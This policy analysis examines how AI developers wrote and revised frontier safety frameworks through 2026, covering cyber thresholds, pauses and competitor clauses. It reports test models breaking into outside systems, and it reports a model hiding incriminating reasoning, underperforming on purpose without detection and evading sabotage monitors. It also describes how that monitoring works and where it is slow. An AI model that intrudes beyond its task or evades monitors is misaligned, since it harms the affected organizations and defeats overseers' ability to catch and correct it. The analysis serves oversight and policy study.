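Agreement was probably easier to reach on biology than it would be in other areas. The three models appeared within weeks of one another and had broadly similar abilities, so it is unsurprising that their developers had similar doubts. The precautions also caused fairly little disruption, because few customers need detailed help with dangerous pathogens and a company can exempt those who do. Cybersecurity is more difficult because defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. A filter that stops an attacker may also stop a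 bank's security team.

### OpenAI's response to Astra

OpenAI slowed its work in the summer of 2026 for two separate reasons. First, OpenAI models undergoing tests broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for completing tasks. Second, OpenAI concluded on August 7 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face incident.

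Because the two-week pause followed a breach, it is weak evidence that thresholds make companies stop. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI described the wider changes as part of raising its standards for more capable models, not just a reaction to the incident. The August 7 decision itself also led OpenAI to pause any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI applied the strictest isolation to work with Astra and other cyber models, and extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools.

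According to OpenAI, the monitoring uses detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates. If they find something suspicious, they pass it to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system raising a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

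That is a substantial burden for a company to accept. But even if everyone met these targets, an hour could pass between the first sign of trouble and a pause, which is a long time for a model that can attack computer systems without help.

On September 1 OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was not enough evidence by itself because the model might have seen the answers during training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. When experts set it to work on a well-protected browser and operating system, it again found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks.

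OpenAI required protection, both during development and before release, against criminals using Astra to attack well-protected systems and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had asked for. In jailbreak tests seeking forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, an attacker would have about even odds of getting through within eight tries. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why OpenAI also needed classifiers and checks on suspicious accounts.

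To test for unauthorized actions, OpenAI gave each model very hard hacking tasks and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI treated this as evidence that Astra was better aligned, though a model might also have left the targets alone if it identified them as a possible trap.

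When Astra went on general release on September 3, OpenAI at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It planned to give defenders wider access later through a program called Daybreak Blue. It applied stricter refusals to accounts it considered risky. A monitor could also stop an agent partway through a task, and OpenAI warned customers that this would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

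One of these safeguards had become less reliable. OpenAI acknowledged at release that Astra could control its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI said this happened mostly when testers had told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall. That is some reassurance, but the monitors are meant for cases in which alignment fails, when a model might try to evade them.

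### Did OpenAI follow its own rule?

OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it specified a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI stopped some work and allowed other work to continue if it met the new requirements. It held back its largest reinforcement learning run and restarted it on August 28, four days before announcing that Astra was Critical, but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold.

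OpenAI could defend this by arguing that the duty to halt applied only to a model that had reached the Critical threshold. Until OpenAI confirmed that its model had done so, the model was only possibly Critical, and by then OpenAI had described the necessary safeguards. But this reading lets a company write the standard, declare that it has met it and designate the model all at once, so the halt never takes effect.

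The same policy can also be read more strictly, because it requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI only forecasts will reach the Critical level. OpenAI did add such safeguards, and they delayed its research at considerable cost. It had expected to update its policy before a model reached that level, but it did not. It was still planning the update in mid-August and set out the requirements for Astra in a series of announcements.

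The threshold therefore influenced what OpenAI did, but it did not determine in advance how much work OpenAI would stop or what would allow that work to resume. An outsider who had read only the 2025 policy could have predicted that OpenAI would add safeguards, but would probably also have expected a complete halt.

OpenAI continued to tighten its procedures after the release. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For research work, it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but that doesn't include the time needed to notice the problem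 and give the order.

### How other companies handled cyber-capable models

Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview although it had no cyber threshold requiring this. In August, it publicly disagreed with OpenAI over whether to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Days later, OpenAI announced its pauses. Both companies were also giving selected partners early access to some models, and neither had stopped development altogether.

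The two positions are hard to compare because the companies assessed different things. OpenAI assessed whether each piece of work with Astra met new security requirements, and paused the work that did not. Anthropic assessed whether the overall risk from its models was low enough. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. It argues that these models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about should cause little harm, and that safeguards would probably prevent most catastrophes. Anthropic was less confident about misalignment it had not discovered, and rated its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment were pervasive.

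Axios also quoted outside views of OpenAI's decision. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and argued that companies should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom thought that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort, but that the length of the pause would depend on market pressure and on how hard it was to verify alignment. Both pointed to the same weakness, which is that neither company had published a test that would show when it had taken enough time.

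In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattack capability but not the critical level. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

Meta disclosed in August 2026 that a model in development had broken into another organization's system. An independent testing company had made a configuration error that let the model reach the internet, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The disclosure did not establish whether the model had crossed Meta's cyber threshold. xAI has no such threshold, so outsiders cannot tell from its policy when to expect additional safeguards.

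At the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

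By then both companies had held back advanced models. OpenAI did so partly because of a written threshold, while Anthropic had no cyber threshold that could trigger the decision. Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2, two days after the announcement, but the July version of the policy was still current. That version sets no conditions for ending the pause, so Anthropic can decide for itself when to resume.

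## How the frameworks have been rewritten since 2023

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework, and OpenAI has published two and is working on a third. The companies have made some rules stricter and others looser, and have often replaced a fixed number or list with a judgment the company will make later.

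Some revisions are easier to trace than others. Anthropic keeps a change log that gives reasons for most of its changes. It has published marked-up comparisons for several small updates, but not for the two largest, versions 2.0 and 3.0. Google DeepMind lists its versions by date and published the latest without a press release.

### Anthropic

According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. Under its testing rules, Anthropic had to evaluate its models at least every three months, keep a sixfold safety margin, and use 1 percent of computing power for elicitation.

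In version 2.0, published in October 2024, Anthropic doubled the interval to six months and dropped the other two numbers. A model that could survive and copy itself without human help would have needed stronger safeguards under version 1.0, but now it would get further testing while Anthropic sped up its preparation of safeguards. Anthropic no longer thought that this ability, at the level it had first considered, justified stronger protection immediately. Version 2.0 also added Anthropic's first threshold for AI research.

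Version 2.1 followed in March 2025. It added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programs, and it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time Anthropic built models at the level below. Anthropic explained that dangerous abilities do not naturally fall into such levels, and it promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Under the old promise, it would have needed tests for level 4 less than two months later, when it first applied its level 3 protections.

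Version 3.0, a complete rewrite from February 2026, ended the unilateral promise to pause and replaced the lists of controls for future models with a description of the argument a developer should be able to make. It also dropped cyber operations, which Anthropic had previously listed as a danger still under study. The change log does not mention this and refers readers to a separate announcement for the reasons behind the rewrite. Six weeks later, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability.

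Anthropic made four smaller updates between April and July. The last, version 3.4, was still current when the company updated its policy page on December 2.

### OpenAI

OpenAI's beta framework of December 2023 required tests at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Version 2, of April 2025, applies to every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and to internal agents that substantially extend what AI can do. OpenAI explained in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could by then sometimes improve its models without a major new training run. A rule tied to training could have missed those improvements.

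OpenAI also fixed a flaw in how the beta measured danger. The beta relied partly on repeating the tests for dangerous abilities with safeguards on, so a model could look safe just by refusing to answer. Version 2 deals first with what the model can do and then with whether its safeguards are robust.

OpenAI's beta framework had four risk categories: cyberattack, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. In version 2, OpenAI kept cyberattack, narrowed the weapons category to biological and chemical ones, and removed persuasion. It replaced autonomy with AI self-improvement, leaving long-range autonomy as a topic for research. It also cut the four risk levels to two: High, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for models that could open new ones.

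On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios reported that most of the document dated back to 2023, although version 2 had already changed its levels and several of its categories. OpenAI rated Astra under the existing thresholds on September 1. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". In November it separately published an account of safeguards for research, internal use and release, and version 2 of the Preparedness Framework appears to remain in force.

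### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's revisions have mostly added material. Its *Our approach to safety* dates version 1.0 to May 2024, version 2.0 to February 2025, version 3.0 to September 2025 and version 3.1 to April 2026. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced that version 3.0 would add a threshold for harmful manipulation. Version 3.0 also extended safety cases, which the company had required only before outside release, to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Version 3.1 added the lower tier of Tracked Capability Levels and the stronger security standard, Security Level 2+.

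Meta has also widened its coverage. Its current framework has a threshold for automated AI research, which METR did not list it as covering in December 2025. xAI's main revision removed its numerical limits on restricted answers and dishonesty.

The table groups the main changes by effect. A few could fit in more than one group, because a vaguer rule is often also looser.

| Kind of change | Company and date | What the company did |
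|---|---|---|
| Tightened | OpenAI, April 2025 | added safeguards against misaligned models in internal use |
| Tightened | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | extended safety cases to some internal deployments |
| Tightened | Google DeepMind, April 2026 | added Tracked Capability Levels and raised its recommended security |
| Tightened | Anthropic, April 2026 | let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside review of Risk Reports |
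| Tightened | Meta, by 2026 | added a threshold for abilities that outpace its testing |
| Loosened | Anthropic, October 2024 | doubled the interval between routine tests |
| Loosened | OpenAI, April 2025 | made outside checks of its test results optional |
| Loosened | Anthropic, May 2025 | stopped requiring its security to withstand sophisticated insiders |
| Loosened | Anthropic, February 2026 | removed its lower threshold for AI research and its unilateral promise to pause |
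| Made less specific | Anthropic, October 2024 | dropped the sixfold margin and the 1 percent rule |
| Made less specific | Anthropic, February 2026 | stopped listing controls for future models |
| Made less specific | xAI, 2026 | dropped its numerical limits |
| Borrowed | OpenAI, April 2025 | adopted reports like Anthropic's and selection criteria like Meta's |
| Moved away from others | OpenAI, April 2025 | removed persuasion |
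| Moved away from others | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | added harmful manipulation |
| Moved away from others | Anthropic, February 2026 | removed cyber operations, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta cover |

### Made less specific: the sixfold margin

Anthropic's original testing interval fit within its safety margin. The company was to test again whenever effective computing power had grown fourfold, and its tests were meant to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase away from a dangerous ability. A model that only just passed one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still fall short of the danger by a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4). At ninefold growth a year, the pace Anthropic uses as an illustration, the sixfold margin amounts to about ten months of progress.

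Anthropic could not predict with any confidence how a model would score with six times the effective computing power, so it could not know whether a test gave a sixfold warning. Anthropic's review of its first year found that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish that margin. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several attempts. The latest round of testing had finished three days late.

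Version 2.0 requires only informal estimates of how further progress would change the results. It replaces the 1 percent rule with a requirement that testers match the effort attackers would probably make. That is arguably a better standard, since 1 percent of a large budget could be far more than a criminal would spend or less than a government would. But an auditor can check whether a company spent 1 percent much more easily than whether it matched a hypothetical attacker's effort.

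### Loosened: the threshold for AI research

From March 2025, Anthropic had two thresholds for a model's ability to do AI research. A model reached the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Once a model reached the lower threshold, Anthropic had to identify the main risks of the model pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them.

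On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the lower AI research threshold in its policy. It acknowledged that showing a model was below this threshold was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of the policy, which no longer had a threshold at that level. A model that could do everything a junior researcher does, and nothing more, would have crossed a threshold under the old policy but crosses no AI research threshold under the new one. Anthropic says in the current text that adding earlier thresholds "may be sensible", but it has not added any.

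In other respects Anthropic now does more. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though the model had not reached the threshold. Its policy now has a separate category for misaligned systems, and its Risk Reports must cover that danger for every released model. A company that can no longer tell whether its models have crossed a threshold may do better to examine all of them, but Anthropic could have done so and kept the threshold.

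Anthropic has also had to clarify the remaining threshold. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. This could mean either that progress had doubled in speed or that researchers had become twice as productive. Anthropic chose the first meaning in version 3.1, and in version 3.4 it excluded cases where AI only keeps progress from slowing.

### Moved apart: persuasion and manipulation

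OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework on April 15, 2025, and Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own on September 22. Between those dates, none of the three companies that pioneered these frameworks had a threshold for either risk.

The two companies were describing similar dangers. OpenAI's old Critical level, which thezvi quotes, covered models that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Google DeepMind's level covers models that could change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings. A chatbot that could talk most voters in a region into ignoring an evacuation order would plausibly have counted as Critical at OpenAI in 2024, and would plausibly reach Google DeepMind's threshold today.

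OpenAI still addresses manipulation through its published rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations that detect and disrupt influence operations. These measures mostly apply to a model already in use, whereas a threshold can delay its release. Google DeepMind based its threshold on its own research into how generative AI manipulates people, so it may have been more confident than OpenAI that it could measure the danger.

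### Borrowed: reports on capabilities and safeguards

In October 2024 Anthropic introduced two linked documents, a Capability Report on what a model can do and a Safeguards Report on whether the protections are good enough. Six months later OpenAI adopted a similar pair. It renamed its existing capability scorecard and added a separate report on how it designs safeguards and checks that they work.

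OpenAI's and Anthropic's reporting matched for about ten months. Anthropic then replaced the practice that OpenAI had copied with Risk Reports, which cover Anthropic's models together, so the two frameworks diverged again even though OpenAI's had not changed. Other companies may also adopt Risk Reports. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI team member, suggests that Google DeepMind could publish something similar.

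### Tightened: the Tracked Capability Levels

Suppose Google finds that a model would help small groups carry out chemical attacks with significant but not severe harm. Under version 3.0, the model would not have reached a Critical Capability Level, so that level's requirements would not have applied, although Google DeepMind said it also applied safeguards below those levels as part of normal development. Under version 3.1, the model reaches a Tracked Capability Level, and Google must assess the risk and respond in proportion. The same GovAI analysis welcomes the requirement to respond earlier but notes that Google does not explain how "significant" differs from "severe" in practice.

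The change less clearly tightens the framework for deceptive models. Version 2.0 had Critical Capability Levels for deceptive reasoning, though Google DeepMind called them exploratory. Version 3.1 puts stealth in the lower tier, and the critical levels in that domain cover models that speed up or automate AI research.

### Why companies gave up fixed rules

One explanation for the shift toward judgment is that companies wrote their first rules before they knew much about testing, then found that some did not work. Anthropic's sixfold margin fits this explanation well, as does its longer testing interval, because Anthropic found that a three-month cycle made its teams prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. OpenAI's critics accept that some of its old rules were bad. The forum analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* harshly criticizes the company's record, but it also says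 that the beta's method of testing safeguards was confused and that its provision for "unknown unknowns" never made sense.

The other explanation is that fixed rules became inconvenient as models came close to triggering them. Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude more insiders from the threats it covers, eight days before first applying that standard to a model. It removed the lower AI research threshold two weeks after admitting how hard it was to show that a model had not crossed it. It also rewrote its threshold for novel biological weapons a month after acknowledging that many existing models would cross it if it were read literally.

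But the timing fits either explanation. A company that wants to avoid a threshold has most reason to change it when a model gets close, which is also when a company applying it honestly is most likely to discover its flaws. It would be more useful to know whether the company tried to follow a rule before dropping it. Anthropic tried to keep its sixfold margin and published an account of where it fell short. OpenAI's beta promised independent third-party audits of its results and tests on models specially trained for the misuse in question. According to the forum analysis, OpenAI ignored both promises. Version 2 provides for outside evaluation only if OpenAI decides that a release warrants it. If OpenAI never held the audits, it cannot have dropped that promise because experience showed they were unworkable.

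The replacement for an old rule is also informative. A company that extends a deadline from three months to six can still miss it, but one that replaces a sixfold margin with an informal estimate has no definite limit to breach, even if the estimate is more honest. xAI's dropped limits look worse in this respect, because xAI could measure how often a model answered restricted questions and could have set a better limit. But the old limits were poor, so dropping them may not have reduced safety much.

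If companies are mainly correcting mistakes, they should sometimes find that they had left too much to judgment, as OpenAI did in 2026. It had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and it was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, blamed this on underestimating what the model could do. OpenAI adopted a fixed rule only after this serious incident, and now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests.

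Companies could settle much of the argument themselves by publishing the verdict under both the old text and the new for the first few models after a revision. If the verdicts and required safeguards matched, the revision was probably a clarification. If the old text would have blocked a model that the new text allowed, the company would have to defend that particular decision, not just its general wish for flexibility. Anthropic's commitment to an outside review roughly once a year will not serve this purpose, because the review covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were sound.

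It would also be informative if companies restored specific numbers to their frameworks. In 2024 Anthropic still called a precise margin an aspirational goal and expected that quantitative predictions might become necessary. Nearly two years later, version 3.4 of its policy sets no such margin, though Anthropic hopes that its recommendations for the industry will become "increasingly specific over time". The science may still be too weak to support one. If tests improve and companies still decline to name a number in advance, it will be harder to believe that immature science was the main obstacle. The evidence so far suggests that Anthropic's 2024 changes mostly reflected lessons from experience and that OpenAI's retreat from outside audits did not. It is unclear whether Anthropic's removal of its lower AI research threshold did.

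## Whether weaker rivals pull standards down or stronger ones pull them up

Rivals can weaken a company's case for an expensive safeguard by winning customers without it, or strengthen that case by showing that the safeguard is affordable. Anthropic cited other developers' behavior as a main reason for rewriting its framework in February 2026, and some observers feared that other companies would then weaken their own promises. But most of the leading companies have since added safeguards. Several developers still release models without any published framework, so weak standards persist, though they have not clearly spread.

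### What the competitor clauses permit

OpenAI has the most detailed clause. If another developer builds or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires for the same kind of danger. It must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- The adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
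- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to back this up.

If a rival has already released a similar model, OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards but not abandon them. This is narrower than Fortune (2025) suggested when it reported that OpenAI would then consider releasing even a critical-risk model. How much the framework's conditions restrain OpenAI depends on the rival. OpenAI's safeguards must still be more protective than the rival's, but almost any filter would meet that condition if the rival's model were open-weight and had no safeguards. In that case, only the condition about overall risk would restrain OpenAI much.

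Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI doesn't say whether a high baseline should make the group stricter or more lenient. OpenAI has to make a public acknowledgment only when it makes a formal adjustment.

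Google's framework states that its safeguards protect society only if other developers provide similar protection. Google may also consider rivals' weaker safeguards when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, so a competitor's safeguards could affect that decision even if Google's rules stay the same.

One of Meta's tests for a Critical model is whether releasing it would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a rival already sells a model that could enable the same attack, then arguably Meta's model would not uniquely enable it, and the threshold has been raised without anyone deciding to raise it. But Meta might compare its model with a world without general-purpose AI, as it does for its High biological threshold, in which case the rival's model would make no difference.

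Anthropic's clauses can only add to its obligations. Appendix A of its policy describes three scenarios, and each requires Anthropic to know a good deal about its competitors.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead | clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model past its threshold for automated AI research | to delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
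| Competitors have strong safety measures | strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | to delay until it matches or exceeds their protection |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement and that Anthropic could adopt it at similar or lower cost | to make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

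Anthropic's two promises to delay don't cover the most likely situation, in which several companies have similar models and at least one is careless. In that situation, Anthropic would not have a clear lead, and not all of its competitors would have strong safety measures. A single competitor with weak safety measures is therefore enough to free Anthropic from both promises, though it could still choose to pause.

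### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's earlier policies had exceptions too. Under the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version broadened this exception, allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government. As GovAI points out, all of Anthropic's commitments were therefore conditional in principle, even though many people had understood the promise to pause as binding.

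Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety framework, published on February 24, 2026, split the old commitments into two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The second contains what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, which it does not promise to do alone.

The gap between the lists is widest for models that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that every developer with such a model be able to argue that even teams backed by leading states could not use it, or steal its weights, to cause a catastrophe. It also recommends that the developer have controls its own chief executive could not get around. Anthropic's plan for itself is substantial and centers on security research, logging and tests of its models' behavior, but Anthropic could complete all of it and still be unable to make that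 argument.

The rewrite also removed the implied promise to pause whenever Anthropic could not keep risk acceptable. According to GovAI, Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards that it could weaken if competitors did less, but it now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Existing safeguards did not change.

In return, Anthropic added the Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic might conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, but justify going ahead partly because it adds little to that risk. If so, it must explain in the reports how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how this affected its decision, and what benefit continuing would bring. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

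Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which each party's best choice depends on what the others do. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

### A worked example

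An invented example shows when this argument holds. Two companies, Alder and Birch, sell equally capable models, and 100 people a year try to use one of the models to do serious harm. Sixty of them look for whichever model is easier to misuse. The other 40 use the model they already have, which is Alder's for 20 and Birch's for 20.

In a hypothetical market with two AI companies, Alder has strong safeguards that stop 90 percent of attacks, and Birch has weak ones that stop 10 percent. Alder's safeguards cost $100 million a year, counting computing power, delays and customers lost to false alarms, while Birch's cost $10 million. Because Birch's safeguards are weaker, its model attracts 80 attackers, of whom 72 succeed. Alder's attracts 20, of whom 2 succeed. In total, 74 of the 100 attackers succeed, even though Alder's safeguards cost $90 million a year more than Birch's.

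The table compares this with the outcomes under different rules. The safeguards that stop 30 percent of attempts cost $25 million, and those that stop 70 percent cost $60 million.

| Rule | Alder stops | Birch stops | Successful attacks a year | Alder's extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, and Alder keeps its safeguards | 90% | 10% | 74 | $90 million |
| A clause lets Alder lower its safeguards, but not to Birch's level | 30% | 10% | 86 | $15 million |
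| A clause makes Birch match Alder, and Birch can see Alder's safeguards | 90% | 90% | 10 | none |
| The same clause, but Birch cannot see them | 90% | 10% | 74 | $90 million |
| A common floor of 70%, which Alder exceeds | 90% | 70% | 26 | $40 million |
| A common floor of 70%, and Alder drops to it | 70% | 70% | 30 | none |

The clause that permits Alder to lower its standards saves it $75 million and leads to 12 more successful attacks, an increase of about a sixth. If the clause had OpenAI's condition about overall risk, Alder might well be unable to justify the change in an honest assessment. A clause for matching a stronger rival gives the best result in the table, but only in Birch's policy. It would have no effect in Alder's, since Alder is already ahead.

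The common floor is less ambitious but provides most of the benefit. Birch spends an extra $50 million to reach it and prevents 48 attacks, as long as Alder keeps its strong safeguards. Alder's last $75 million, which takes it from 30 to 90 percent, prevents only 12. Because attackers look for the weakest model, each dollar spent there prevents about six times as many attacks. Even if Alder responds to the floor by cutting its own safeguards to 70 percent, far fewer attacks succeed than when only Alder was careful.

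Now suppose there is no floor and Alder withdraws its model until Birch improves. If all of Alder's attackers switch to Birch, 90 attacks succeed instead of 74, which is the outcome Anthropic fears. But if the 20 who were using Alder's model out of habit give up, 72 succeed, and the pause helps slightly. The case for staying in the market also depends on Alder keeping its safeguards strong. If it had already weakened them to block only 30 percent of attacks, staying would reduce the number that succeed only from 90 to 86.

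The example assumes Birch's model would be the same whether or not Alder stays, which favors staying. But competition from Alder could push Birch to build a more dangerous model sooner, and a pause by Alder could persuade a government to impose the floor.

### Karnofsky's defense and his critics

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, had worked with METR on the original idea in 2023. He says the policies were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, to try out practices that regulators could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause was never one of the main goals.

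Karnofsky says the old policy worked well when its goals were difficult but achievable. It got many departments at Anthropic to cooperate on making models resistant to jailbreaks in a few dangerous areas, which he doubts would have happened otherwise. But Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would reach the next level within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed attackers by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar.

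He thought this distorted Anthropic's judgment. If admitting that a model has crossed a threshold would stop the company's work, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that it has not. They should assess the risk more honestly if their conclusion would not stop work.

Karnofsky also doubts that a company would know when to pause. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could not show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A company that paused with evidence this uncertain would struggle to convince others to follow. Karnofsky thinks it would look alarmist, and that some competitors would use the pause to try to overtake it. He rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from mutual restraint but each is tempted to break it, because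 he thinks some of Anthropic's competitors do not want restraint.

In GovAI's analysis, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund largely accept the collective-action argument but worry about what Anthropic gave up. They argue that the promise to pause increased the damage to Anthropic's reputation if it released a model without adequate safeguards. An actual pause would also have been a credible warning, whereas a Risk Report in which Anthropic finds the risk unacceptable and then defends the release will attract less attention. They are less concerned than they might be because they doubt Anthropic would ever have paused. They think it is better to drop a promise openly than to keep it and use the exception, because using it would tempt the company to understate how much risk it was adding.

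Other critics answer that a promise means little if a company can rewrite it once it becomes hard to keep. Some say that Anthropic employees had repeatedly described the policy to them as binding. Karnofsky regrets that the original policy seemed so strongly to be a unilateral commitment. He points out, correctly, that his earlier writing on if-then commitments discussed escape clauses, but Anthropic didn't use its escape clause. Anthropic still says in its policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others press ahead without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise because it expected a problem, although the old policy already had an exception for much the same problem.

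Critics also object to treating "cautious" as a permanent quality of a company. A careful developer that races to keep up with a careless one may stop being careful, and then there is less reason to want it at the front. Anthropic can reply that it kept its existing safeguards. That is a good reply for now, but it weakens if more capable models need protections that Anthropic recommends only for the industry as a whole.

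GovAI's most practical criticism is that Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals, or a requirement that its board approve the release of models above a certain capability. The collective-action argument does not explain why it didn't, since these promises would be a fairly small burden even if no competitor copied them.

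The disagreement has continued inside the companies. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, said he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to a race with OpenAI, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). He thought neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with his description of the danger but said he believed Anthropic was trying its best. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

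Axios also quoted the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, applying the same argument to countries. He said the United States could not pause because China would not. If each company waits for its competitors and each government waits for its rivals, nobody will go first. Bessent may be right about China, but his argument is only against pausing. A country could still require safeguards that do not slow its companies much.

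### Matching depends on seeing a rival's safeguards

A clause that lets a company lower its safeguards when a rival's are weaker is easier to trigger than one that requires it to match a rival's stronger safeguards, because weakness is easier to prove. Anyone can download an open-weight model and see which dangerous questions it answers, and one working jailbreak proves that a filter can fail. Strong safeguards are harder to confirm because failed jailbreaks don't rule out a later success, and outsiders cannot see how well a company protects its weights.

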